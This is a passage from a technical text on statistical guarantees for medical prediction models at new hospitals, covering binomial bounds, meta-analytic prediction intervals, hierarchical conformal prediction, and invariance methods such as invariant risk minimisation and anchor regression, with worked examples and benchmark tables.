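For $k = 59$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is 4.95%, so if a model is tested at 59 fresh hospitals and fails at none, we can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than 5% of new hospitals. With ten hospitals and no failures, the limit is about 26%. For larger $k$ the limit is roughly $3/k$, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 hospitals without a failure.

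The 95% describes the test, not the individual model. If a model fails at more than 5% of hospitals, fewer than one in 20 such tests will show no failure. The probability that a model that passed is good also depends on how good models usually are, which the test does not measure.

For $\gamma = 0.1$, learning from a class of 1,000 models took 100 hospitals in the earlier example. Checking one fixed model takes 29.

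The rule extends to tests with some failures. If $r$ of the $k$ hospitals fail, the upper limit is the value of $\gamma$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{k}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{k-i} = \delta.$$

This is the exact binomial bound. For $\delta = 0.05$ it gives the following limits on the share of new hospitals that fail.

| Fresh hospitals | No failure | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
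| 10 | 26% | 39% | 51% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

To keep the limit at 5%, the team needs 93 hospitals to allow one failure and 124 to allow two. A larger test that allows some failures is less likely to reject a good model. A model that fails at only 1% of hospitals has a 55% chance of passing a test of 59 hospitals with no failures allowed, but an 87% chance of passing a test of 124 with two allowed. The team must choose the design in advance. If it keeps adding hospitals until the result looks good, a bad model gets several chances to pass and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

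### When each hospital supplies few patients

The team never sees a hospital's true error, only the share of $m$ sampled patients that the model mislabels. A safety margin deals with this. Suppose a hospital passes only if its measured error is at most $\tau - \varepsilon$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a hospital whose true error exceeds $\tau$ passes by luck with probability at most $\beta = e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. A random hospital then passes with probability at most $1 - \gamma(1-\beta)$, so $k$ passes in a row imply

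$$\gamma \le \frac{1-\delta^{1/k}}{1-\beta}$$

with the same confidence. For $\tau = 0.3$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 1,000 patients per hospital, $\beta$ is 0.007, and the limit for 59 hospitals rises only from 4.95% to 4.98%. With 100 patients per hospital it rises to 12.6%.

This test uses 59,000 labelled patients, whereas min-max training on 100 hospitals needed 1.2 million in the earlier example. The test needs fewer patients because its margin is wider, it measures only one model, and its calculation allows for an occasional misleading measurement.

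The margin makes the test harder to pass. A model with a true error of 0.22 at every hospital is well within the threshold of 0.3. But about 1% of its measured errors will exceed 0.25, so it has nearly an even chance of failing at one or more of the 59 hospitals.

### Why the test hospitals must be fresh

Suppose a team tests 1,000 models on the same 59 hospitals and keeps one that never fails. If every model fails at 10% of hospitals, independently of the others, each passes all 59 with probability $0.9^{59}$, or 0.2%, and the chance that at least one passes is 86%. The team would then report an upper limit of 5% on the share of hospitals where its model fails, when the true share is 10%.

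To correct for the selection, the team can divide $\delta$ by the number of models it compared. Certifying a limit of 5% then requires 117 hospitals for 20 models and 194 for 1,000. This is the counting argument for finite hypothesis classes again, so testing models on reused hospitals is a form of learning.

A team can reuse hospitals in less obvious ways than comparing models on them. If it retrains after a failure and tests at the same hospitals again, it has chosen the new model partly based on results there. The same is true if it used those hospitals to set the model's alarm threshold or decide when to stop training. Using fresh hospitals is also not enough if they volunteered for the study, because volunteers may not be random draws from $P$.

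### Prediction intervals from a meta-analysis

Few teams have 59 hospitals to spare for the zero-failure rule. The rule also discards information, since it counts a hospital with an error of 0.29 the same as one with 0.12. A random-effects meta-analysis uses the errors themselves, but it assumes that the true errors $e_i$ at the test hospitals are draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$. It treats each measured error as $e_i$ plus sampling noise. One can estimate $\sigma_B^2$ by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the measured errors.

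Two intervals follow from this model, and they answer different questions:

$$\text{confidence interval for the mean:}\quad \hat\mu \pm t\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu),$$

$$\text{prediction interval for a new hospital:}\quad \hat\mu \pm t\sqrt{\hat\sigma_B^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)$ is the standard error of the estimated mean, and $t$ is a multiplier from Student's distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom (some analysts use $k-2$).

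The ten errors from the quantile estimation example run from 0.12 to 0.28, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.049. If each error comes from 1,000 patients, the noise variance is about 0.00016, which leaves $\hat\sigma_B = 0.048$. The standard error of the mean is 0.016 and $t$ is 2.26, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.16 to 0.24 and the 95% prediction interval is 0.09 to 0.31.

A hospital manager needs the second interval. With more test hospitals, the first interval shrinks towards a point, but the second never becomes narrower than about 0.11 to 0.29 because hospitals differ. Reporting only the confidence interval will therefore make the model's performance at a new hospital look more predictable than it is.

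If errors are assumed to be normally distributed across hospitals, these ten hospitals give a 95% confidence limit of roughly 15% on the share of hospitals with an error above 0.3, compared with 26% from the zero-failure rule. But ten values are too few to tell whether the assumption holds. Suppose the error is 0.70 at one hospital in ten and close to 0.195 at the rest. There is a 35% chance that ten test hospitals include none of the high-error ones. The estimate of $\sigma_B$ is then close to zero, and the prediction interval is a narrow band around 0.195 that misses 10% of hospitals instead of the intended 5%. The zero-failure rule's limit of 26% is still correct, because the true share above 0.3 is 10%.

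With few hospitals, the standard deviation is hard to estimate even if the error rates are normally distributed. In the example, the data are compatible with a standard deviation anywhere between about 0.03 and 0.09. The multiplier $t$ allows for this uncertainty, and it grows to 2.78 with five hospitals and 4.30 with three. Error rates cannot be exactly normal because they lie between 0 and 1. Analysts therefore often fit the model to $\ln(e/(1-e))$ and convert the interval back to error rates.

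### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Setting hospitals aside for testing leaves fewer for training. Leave-one-hospital-out validation uses each hospital for both. The team trains a model on all hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. With $n$ hospitals, the average of the $n$ test errors is an unbiased estimate of the average error that a model trained on $n-1$ random hospitals makes at a new one.

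The binomial bound does not apply to these $n$ results, because it requires one fixed model and independent tests. The team has instead tested $n$ different models, any two of which share $n-2$ training hospitals, and it will use another model trained on all $n$. Suppose, as an artificial example, that an algorithm returns a good model if the number of training hospitals is odd and one that guesses at random if it is even. With 60 hospitals, all 60 leave-one-out models are trained on 59 hospitals and pass, but the final model is trained on all 60 and guesses at random.

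Algorithms used in practice are more stable than that, and leave-one-hospital-out errors are usually informative. These errors can also go into a random-effects model, but they are dependent, so the resulting interval is approximate. Turning them into a guarantee that holds for any algorithm requires changing the prediction itself.

### Conformal prediction with one patient from each hospital

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a numerical outcome, the set is usually an interval. The method assumes nothing about the shape of any distribution, but its standard form requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning their order carries no information. Patients grouped by hospital violate this requirement.

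Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, restored it by using one random patient from each hospital, as Garg and colleagues later did for learning. In the version with separate training and calibration hospitals, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on some of the hospitals, for instance to predict a patient's length of stay.
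2. Draw one patient at random from each of $k$ other hospitals, the calibration hospitals.
3. Compute each patient's score, which measures how badly the model's prediction fits. For length of stay, this can be the difference in days between prediction and truth.
4. Sort the scores and let $T$ be the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(k+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
5. For a patient at a new hospital, return every outcome whose score would be at most $T$.

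The new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ ranks among all the scores, so it is at most $T$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With nine calibration hospitals and $\alpha = 0.1$, step 4 selects the ninth score, which is the largest. If that score is 4.5 days and the model predicts a six-day stay, the interval runs from 1.5 to 10.5 days.

With eight hospitals, step 4 still requires the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the procedure has to return every possible outcome. It therefore needs at least nine calibration hospitals to rule out any outcome at 90% coverage, and at least 19 at 95%. (Dunn and colleagues use a slightly stricter convention for borderline outcomes, which raises the first minimum to ten.) If the model is poor, the sets become large, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

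### Using all the patients

One patient per hospital is a small sample, and the result depends on which patient the team draws. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 observations, Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times on the same dataset. The upper end of the interval for one input ranged from 1.6 to 3.6. When they combined 100 draws each time, it ranged only from 2.4 to 2.7.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, removed the random draw. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives each calibration hospital a weight of $1/(k+1)$, which its patients share equally. The remaining $1/(k+1)$ belongs to the new hospital, and the method places this weight at infinity because the new hospital's scores are unknown. $T$ is the smallest value for which the total weight at or below it is at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage is at least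 $1-\alpha$ and, if scores from different hospitals never tie, at most $1-\alpha+2/(k+1)$.

The minimum for 90% coverage is again nine hospitals, but the result with so few is hardly useful. The nine together have a weight of exactly 0.9, so $T$ has to be the largest score of any patient at any of them. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that, with $k$ hospitals, the method takes the quantile of the observed scores at level $(1-\alpha)(k+1)/k$. For 90% coverage this level is 94.7% with 19 hospitals and 90.9% with 100.

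Lee and colleagues compared this method with three others in a simulation with a target of 80% coverage. They used half of the groups for training and half for calibration.

| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.4 | 81.3% | 3.8 |
| One observation per group | 81.8% | 4.8 | 80.5% | 3.9 |
| Pooled distributions | 76.6% | 4.4 | 79.5% | 3.7 |
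| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.7 | 96.3% | 6.3 |

The "pooled distributions" method averages the score distributions of the calibration groups and leaves out the weight at infinity. Its intervals are the narrowest, but with ten calibration groups its coverage fell short of the target. Double conformal prediction takes a high quantile within each group and then a high quantile of those quantiles. Its intervals are wider than necessary because it splits $\alpha$ between the two stages.

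### What the coverage refers to

In these methods, 90% coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the truth for one random patient at one random new hospital. This is the average goal applied to sets. The sets could contain the truth for 90% of patients at every hospital, or for every patient at nine hospitals in ten and for none at the tenth.

In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) adapted the most-hospitals goal instead. They require that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the sets contain the truth for a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of the patients sampled at the new hospital. For each calibration hospital, the procedure finds the score $S_i$ that covers a share $1-\alpha$ of its patients (with a small correction for sample size). It then sorts these $k$ scores and uses the one in position $\lceil(1-\gamma)(k+1)\rceil$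 as the threshold $T$. The argument about ranks applies without change because each hospital contributes a single score.

For $\gamma = 0.05$ this takes only 19 calibration hospitals, whereas the zero-failure rule takes 59. The numbers differ because the conformal guarantee averages over the draw of the calibration hospitals as well as the new one. If the threshold is the largest of 19 values, a new hospital exceeds it with probability at most $1/20$ on average over those draws. But the chance of drawing 19 hospitals whose threshold is exceeded by more than 5% of new hospitals can be as high as $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. With 59 hospitals that chance is below 5%, so a regulator who wants confidence in one particular product needs the larger number.

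Duchi and colleagues also found a way to make leave-one-hospital-out validation rigorous. Let $h_{-i}$ be the model trained without hospital $i$, and let $S_i$ come from its scores at hospital $i$. With $T$ chosen from the $S_i$ as before, the interval for a new patient $x$ is

$$\left[\min_i h_{-i}(x) - T,\;\; \max_i h_{-i}(x) + T\right].$$

This guarantee holds for any training algorithm, even the odd-and-even algorithm above, because the interval uses only the leave-one-out models, not the untested one.

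They tested both procedures on estimating dopamine concentrations, between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar, from electrode currents. Each of 15 electrodes counted as a domain and supplied about 20,000 measurements. They used five electrodes for training and calibration and ten for testing. The leave-one-out method gave narrower intervals. When the guarantee had to hold for more than roughly two thirds of new electrodes, the split method returned the whole range from 0 to 2,000, whatever share of each electrode's measurements the intervals had to cover. But with 50 wildlife cameras as domains, the split method gave the smaller sets.

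### What a few local labels add

These sets are often wide because one unusual calibration hospital can determine the threshold for all hospitals. Duchi and colleagues correct for this with a small labelled sample from the new hospital, which they use to estimate a typical large score there. They make the same estimate at each calibration hospital, using an equally small sample, and divide each $S_i$ by its hospital's estimate. The new hospital's threshold is the chosen quantile of these ratios, multiplied by the new hospital's own estimate. With 30 labelled measurements per electrode, or 20 photographs per camera, the average set became smaller at moderate coverage levels and the guarantee still held.

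Mallick and colleagues solve a related problem, in which the new hospital has already supplied outcomes for $o$ patients and another patient arrives. They can't add these outcomes directly to the calibration data, because the new hospital has a fixed number of them while the other hospitals' sizes arose differently. Their method therefore picks a random "donor" from the hospitals with more than $o$ patients, removes it from the calibration data, and treats the new hospital as if it had the donor's size. It uses half of the $o$ outcomes to adjust the model to the new hospital and adds the other half to the calibration scores.

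The local scores add little if the donor is large, so the main benefit is the adjusted model. With $o = 20$ and a donor of 100 patients, the weight at infinity falls by only 11%. This lowers the minimum for 90% coverage from nine calibration hospitals to eight, but the donor is an additional hospital, so the total is still nine. The proof also assumes that a hospital's size is unrelated to its data distribution. This is doubtful in medicine because large hospitals often receive more severe cases.

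### Learning the sets directly

The conformal methods start from an ordinary model and add a threshold. Tsibulsky and colleagues instead train a model to produce good label sets. They look for the model with the smallest sets among those that include each label for at least 90% of the patients who have it, at as many new domains as possible. Small sets matter because a model that always returned every label would reach 90% everywhere but be useless.

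Learning such a model is much harder than checking it. If hospitals can be arbitrary, no finite number of training hospitals may be enough, as the previous section explained. Even if measurements are normally distributed, learning with two labels, 20 measurements and $\gamma = \delta = 0.05$ would take about 38,000 hospitals if the unspecified constant were 1. The zero-failure rule still applies, so once a team has trained such a model by any method, it can certify the model with 59 fresh hospitals.

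The training method, SET-COVER, penalises the model for including wrong labels and for omitting right ones. The omission penalty has a separate weight for each label in each training domain. That weight rises while the model is below 90% for that label and domain, and falls once it is above. Tsibulsky and colleagues compared SET-COVER with pooled training, which returns one label, and with a conformal method that sets a separate threshold for each training domain and includes a label if it passes any of these thresholds. Each table cell gives the share of unseen domains where the model reached 90% for every label, and then the typical number of labels per set.

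| Method | Tumour images (2 labels) | Satellite images (3 labels) | Wildlife photographs (3 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 63%, 1.00 | 8%, 1.00 | 71%, 1.00 |
| Separate thresholds | 93%, 1.79 | 43%, 1.17 | 86%, 2.00 |
| SET-COVER | 71%, 1.05 | 72%, 1.10 | 82%, 1.01 |

SET-COVER was clearly best on the satellite images. On the tumour images, separate thresholds reached the target far more often, but mostly by returning both labels, which doesn't help a pathologist. SET-COVER's advantage over pooled training on the tumour images was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The domains in the tumour dataset were 43 patients from five hospitals, so the experiment tests generalisation to new patients and provides little evidence about new hospitals.

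### One named hospital

All of these guarantees concern a random new hospital, but the manager of a particular clinic would like one that holds for that clinic, whatever its patients are like. Duchi and colleagues prove that this is essentially impossible without data from the clinic. They consider methods that are given the hospital's identity and produce intervals of the same length for all of its patients. Suppose such a method is guaranteed, for every possible distribution, to cover a share $1-\alpha$ of patients at each individual hospital with probability at least 95%. If no single hospital has a positive probability under $P$, then at almost every hospital its intervals must be infinitely long with probability at least 95%.

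The result also applies to finite lists of hospitals. With $n$ training hospitals and $N$ equally likely hospitals in the country, the probability of an infinite interval is at least $0.95 - 2\sqrt{n/N}$. With 50 training hospitals and the 2,000 hospitals of the earlier example, the probability is at least 63% at each hospital. The two-world argument applies to the clinic because it is probably not among the training hospitals.

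The team can get a guarantee for the clinic's type of hospital by defining a few groups in advance, such as small rural hospitals. A variant of the conformal method by Duchi and colleagues then achieves its coverage within each group. But each group needs enough calibration hospitals of its own, and the guarantee is still an average over the hospitals in the group.

The most direct solution for the clinic itself is a local test. If the model mislabels 44 of 200 randomly chosen local patients, the binomial bound gives 95% confidence that its error there is at most about 27%. The bound does not depend on $P$, so it is valid even if the clinic is unlike every hospital in the training data.

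## When do invariance and causal assumptions guarantee more than random sampling does?

Suppose a model can base a diagnosis on two features, a clinical sign and a mark that one type of scanner leaves on its images. At every hospital, a patient has the disease with probability 0.8 if the sign is present and 0.2 if it is absent, so the sign agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. The proportion of patients with the sign varies between hospitals. At hospitals drawn from $P$, staff send most of the sickest patients to that scanner, and the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 85 to 95% of patients (90% on average). At one hospital outside $P$, staff do the opposite, and the mark agrees for only 10%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign and the mark are independent.

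| Model | Error at hospitals from $P$ | Error at the outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Follow the mark | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.90 |

Combining the features does not reduce the error at hospitals from $P$. If the mark is right for 90% of patients, it is right in 69% of the cases where the two features disagree, so the best combined rule also follows the mark.

If the new hospital comes from $P$, the mark is the better choice for all three goals. Its error averages 0.10 and never exceeds 0.15. Min-max training also selects it, because its worst error at the training hospitals is below the sign's 0.20. The sign is better only if the model may be used outside $P$. If a share $q$ of the hospitals where the model is used resemble the outside one, the mark's average error is $0.1 + 0.8q$, which exceeds 0.20 when $q$ is above $1/8$. Data from $P$ contain no information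 about $q$.

They do contain a hint, however, because the mark's reliability varies between training hospitals and the sign's does not. Invariance methods treat such variation as a warning that a relation may change further elsewhere. This is an assumption, since a relation whose reliability varies between 85% and 95% might never reverse, and one that holds at 50 hospitals might fail at the next.

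### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They assume that some set $S^*$ of features determines the label in the same way everywhere:

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e),$$

where $e$ denotes the hospital. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution at every hospital and is independent of the features in $S^*$. The features themselves may have any distribution. For every set $S$ of features, the method tests whether the label depends on $X_S$ in the same way at all training hospitals. It then returns the features that all accepted sets have in common.

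The example has four sets to test, and only the sign by itself passes. The empty set fails because hospitals where more patients have the sign also have more disease. The two sets that include the mark fail because its reliability varies.

If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a set that is truly invariant, the method accepts $S^*$ with probability at least 95%. When it does, every feature it returns belongs to $S^*$, because it returns only features that are in all the accepted sets. But it may miss some features in $S^*$. If the sign were equally common everywhere, the disease would be too, so the empty set would also pass and the method would return no features. Testing every subset is also difficult, since 20 features already have about a million subsets.

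Peters and colleagues show that in a linear causal model, the direct causes of the label form such a set $S^*$ if hospitals differ only through interventions on variables other than the label. A predictor that uses exactly these causes therefore remains valid at a new hospital, whatever its mix of patients or use of scanners. The guarantee does not cover a hospital where the label arises differently, for instance because of different coding habits.

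*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger et al., 2026) uses vasopressors to illustrate which medical relations to trust. These drugs raise blood pressure, and this should hold at any hospital. They also correlate with death because doctors give them to severely ill patients, but that correlation can change with treatment policy.

A clinical sign is often an effect of a disease. Suppose the disease causes the sign in 80% of ill patients, and 20% of healthy patients also have it. The sign agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time at every hospital. But a patient with the sign has an 80% chance of being ill where half of all patients are ill, and only 31% where 10% are. The method would reject this sign if prevalence varied. In the running example, however, the sign behaves like a risk factor.

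An invariant relation also doesn't ensure a constant error rate. If only 5% of patients without the sign were ill, the error rate from using the sign to predict illness would range from 5% to 20%, depending on the proportion of patients who had it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

With images, nobody can list the candidate features in advance, because a single pixel has no causal role. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore learn the features from the data. Their method looks for a representation $\Phi(x)$ on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible at every training hospital:

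$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{i=1}^n R_{D_i}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_{D_i}(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } i.$$

The risk $R$ has to measure how accurate the predicted probabilities are. If it only counted mistakes, the mark would satisfy the constraint, because following the mark is the best rule at every hospital in $P$. With logarithmic loss, the best classifier based on the mark outputs a probability of 0.85 at one hospital and 0.95 at another, so no single classifier based on the mark is best at both. The best classifier based on the sign outputs 0.8 at each hospital.

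The constraint is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Imagine multiplying all of the model's scores by a number $w$, which makes the model more or less confident. If the model is well calibrated at a hospital, a small change of $w$ away from 1 does not reduce the loss there. The practical method, called IRMv1, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left[ R_{D_i}(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_{D_i}(w\Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

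Suppose the mark agrees with the label for 85% of patients at one training hospital and 95% at the other. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to the label the mark indicates is overconfident at the first hospital and underconfident at the second. Its slopes are $+0.11$ and $-0.11$, so the penalty is 0.012 at each. A model that uses the sign instead has no penalty, but its logarithmic loss is 0.50, compared with an average of 0.33 for the mark. Of these two models, the one that uses the sign has the lower IRMv1 objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 15.

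The target set consists of all hospitals that interventions on a common causal model can produce, provided that the causal relations don't form a loop, the average label given its direct causes stays the same, and the noise in the label stays within a finite range. The noise level can therefore differ between hospitals, which Peters and colleagues do not allow. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance at the training hospitals extends to the whole set if those hospitals are diverse enough. With $d$ measurements and a representation of rank $r$, this requires about $d - r + d/r$ hospitals, for example 12 if $d = 20$ and $r = 10$. They had no such theorem for nonlinear models.

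They also prove that min-max training cannot replace the invariance constraint. Under standard regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In the sign-and-mark example, every such average is lower when the predictor uses the mark.

The coloured digits in the section on quantile training come from this paper. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three domains, but the colour's relation to the label reverses in the test domain.

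| Training method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled, on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This is almost exactly the situation in the sign-and-mark example, where the method lost 17 points of accuracy in training but gained 50 in the test domain.

But IRMv1 can also fail on very simple problems. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that it can miss a natural invariance and generalise worse than pooled training, even with unlimited patients. They trace the problem to the gap between the practical penalty and the original constraint. A variant of the running example shows how this happens. Suppose the sign agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time, code everything as $-1$ or $+1$, and use squared loss. The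 score

$$0.625 \times \text{sign} + 0.331 \times \text{mark}$$

then has a penalty of exactly zero at both training hospitals. Its squared error is 0.20 at one and 0.27 at the other, lower than the 0.36 of the best score based on the sign alone, so IRMv1 prefers it. At the outside hospital its squared error is 0.76, while that of the sign is still 0.36. The original constraint would reject this score, because patients with the same score have different risks of disease at the two training hospitals. Here the failure affects only the score's confidence. Its yes-or-no answers still follow the sign.

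### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2021, protects against a limited set of shifts. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, Londschien and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_\beta \sum_{e} \left[ \sum_{i \in e} (y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + (\gamma_A - 1)\, \frac{1}{n_e} \Big( \sum_{i \in e} (y_i - x_i\beta) \Big)^2 \right],$$

where $n_e$ is the number of patients at hospital $e$ and $\gamma_A \ge 1$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The subscript distinguishes it from the share $\gamma$ of failing hospitals.) At $\gamma_A = 1$ this is pooled least squares. Larger values penalise a model whose predictions are too high on average at some hospitals and too low at others.

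Each hospital's mean squared error is the variance of its residuals plus the square of their mean. The objective multiplies the squared mean by $\gamma_A$ and leaves the variance unchanged. It therefore equals the expected squared error if every hospital's mean residual were $\sqrt{\gamma_A}$ times as large. For example, if differences between laboratory analysers shift predictions by 0.1 at the training hospitals, then $\gamma_A = 9$ prepares the model for shifts of 0.3. In a linear model, the guarantee covers new hospitals that shift in the same directions as the training hospitals, up to $\sqrt{\gamma_A}$ times as far.

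Anchor regression does not always protect against a reversed mark. Suppose half of the patients at every hospital are ill. Then the sign and the mark each appear in half of the patients, however reliable the mark is. Every linear score without a constant term has a mean residual of zero at every hospital, so the penalty vanishes. For any $\gamma_A$, the method therefore returns the pooled least squares model, which follows the mark.

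| Method | What it looks for | New hospitals covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or min-max training | Low average or worst error at training hospitals | Random draws from $P$ |
| Invariant causal prediction | Features with the same relation to the label at all training hospitals | Any feature distribution, if the label depends on its direct causes as before |
| Invariant risk minimisation | A representation on which one classifier is best at all training hospitals | Any feature distribution, if the average label given its direct causes is the same and its noise is bounded |
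| Anchor regression | Low squared error and similar mean residuals | Shifts in directions seen in training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma_A}$ times as large |

The last three rows apply only if the method finds the right features or coefficients, which depends on the number and diversity of training hospitals.

### How many hospitals invariance needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated this number for a simple model. Each patient has a label $y = \pm 1$, some invariant features whose average is $y\mu_c$ at every hospital, and $d_e$ environmental features whose average, $y\mu_e$, varies by hospital. All features are normally distributed, and the classifier receives a mixture of them as input. Every hospital supplies unlimited patients, so any failure comes from having too few hospitals.

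If the mixture is linear and the number of training hospitals $n$ exceeds $d_e$, invariant risk minimisation returns the best invariant predictor, apart from exceptional cases. If $n \le d_e$, its best solution uses environmental features.

For instance, suppose there are two kinds of scanner mark and two training hospitals. In ill patients, the first mark averages 1.5 standard deviations above zero at hospital 1 and 0.5 at hospital 2, while the second averages 0.5 at hospital 1 and 1.5 at hospital 2. Healthy patients' averages are the negatives of these. Each mark's strength differs between the hospitals, but the sum of the two marks is equally informative at both, so it looks invariant. Predicting illness from the sum gives an error of 8% at both hospitals, compared with 20% for the sign. At a new hospital where both marks' associations with illness are reversed, the sum's error is 92%.

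A third training hospital would usually expose this sum, because its marks would add up to something else. In general, each hospital rules out one way of combining the marks, so ruling them all out takes two hospitals for one mark and 101 for 100 marks. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect high-dimensional data to have far more environmental features than training environments. With few enough hospitals, a model that uses only environmental features can have lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

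When the mixture is nonlinear, the number of training hospitals no longer provides a guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the invariant features for patients who resemble those at the training hospitals and uses all features for everyone else. On the training data, it differs from the best invariant predictor for a tiny fraction of patients. With 100 environmental features, one setting of their bound puts this fraction below four in a million. The penalty is also tiny, so the two models score almost the same on the training objective. Yet at a hospital far enough from all training hospitals, the constructed model predicts almost exactly as a model trained on pooled data would. If the association between the environmental features and the outcome reverses strongly enough there, its error can exceed 97%.

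Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a model exists and scores nearly as well as the best one, but not that training a neural network would find it. A guarantee based on the objective still has to exclude it, and the only remedy they identify is training environments that approximately cover all possible ones. In that case, they argue, pooled or min-max training should do just as well. Their results also extend to several later methods, including those that penalise differences in risk between hospitals.

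### Necessary and sufficient conditions

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* asks what any successful method must achieve. Its goal is a model that is the best in its class at every possible hospital. Two conditions are necessary:

- The model must be the best in its class at every training hospital.
- Its representation must keep all the information in the record about the invariant features.

If the training hospitals cover all values of the causal features, and the record does not confuse causal values that imply different risks, the first condition becomes sufficient together with any one of the following:

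- The representation contains only invariant information.
- The training hospitals cover every combination of causal and environmental features.
- The model remains the best after every transformation of the data that leaves the invariant features unchanged.

A team with data from only a few hospitals cannot check the three additional conditions. According to the paper, methods that try to enforce them often violate a necessary condition. One popular method trains the representation to have the same distribution at every hospital. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 40% at another. A model using this representation must predict illness for the same share of patients at both, so it cannot be accurate at both, and its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 30%.

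Another approach compresses the representation to remove superfluous information, but this can also remove invariant features that weren't needed in the training domains. One experiment trained models to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested them on sketches. Making the compression a hundred times stronger reduced accuracy on the sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%.

The framework assumes that the causal features contain all the record's information about the label. The sign-and-mark example violates this assumption, because the mark adds information beyond the sign. The best rule follows the mark at hospitals from $P$ but reverses it at the outside hospital, so no model is best at both. The sign model fails the first necessary condition, though it is the only one of the two models with tolerable error everywhere.

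*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* makes the opposite assumption, that unstable features always add information within a hospital. It proves that a predictor restricted to stable features then has a higher minimum loss at every hospital than one that uses both kinds. In the example, knowing the sign leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, while knowing both features leaves 0.36 bits at a hospital where the mark agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients. But using the mark safely requires information about how it behaves at that hospital. The paper proposes training on both kinds of feature while randomly hiding some, which under its assumptions ensures that the model uses the stable ones. The model can still rely on a mark whose correlation with the diagnosis has reversed.

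### Do invariance methods beat pooled training?

In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that newer algorithms did not consistently beat pooled training under fair rules for selecting models. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* repeats the comparison on five image collections from their benchmark, DomainBed. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the model is tested on a domain it did not train on. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

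| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraInc | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 73.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| Equal risk across domains (VREx) | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
| Matching representations (DANN) | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 62.6 |
| Matching within subgroups (SRA) | 76.4 | 86.3 | 66.4 | 49.5 | 44.5 | 64.6 |
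| Weight averaging (SWAD) | 79.1 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with invariant risk minimisation | 78.8 | 88.1 | 70.4 | 49.6 | 39.9 | 65.4 |

The VLCS figure for pooled training must be a misprint, because it would have to be 77.5 to give the average of 63.3. With either figure, invariant risk minimisation does about as well as pooled training on four collections and much worse on DomainNet. The largest improvement comes from SWAD, which averages a neural network's weights from several stages of training and makes no causal assumption. Adding invariant risk minimisation to SWAD reduces the average by 1.5 points.

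SRA, the paper's own method, matches representations only among images for which the model makes similar predictions, so a difference in prevalence does less harm. The paper claims that SRA beats every baseline on every dataset, but its table shows otherwise for VLCS and OfficeHome. SRA's average gain over pooled training is also modest, at 1.3 points compared with 3.6 for SWAD.

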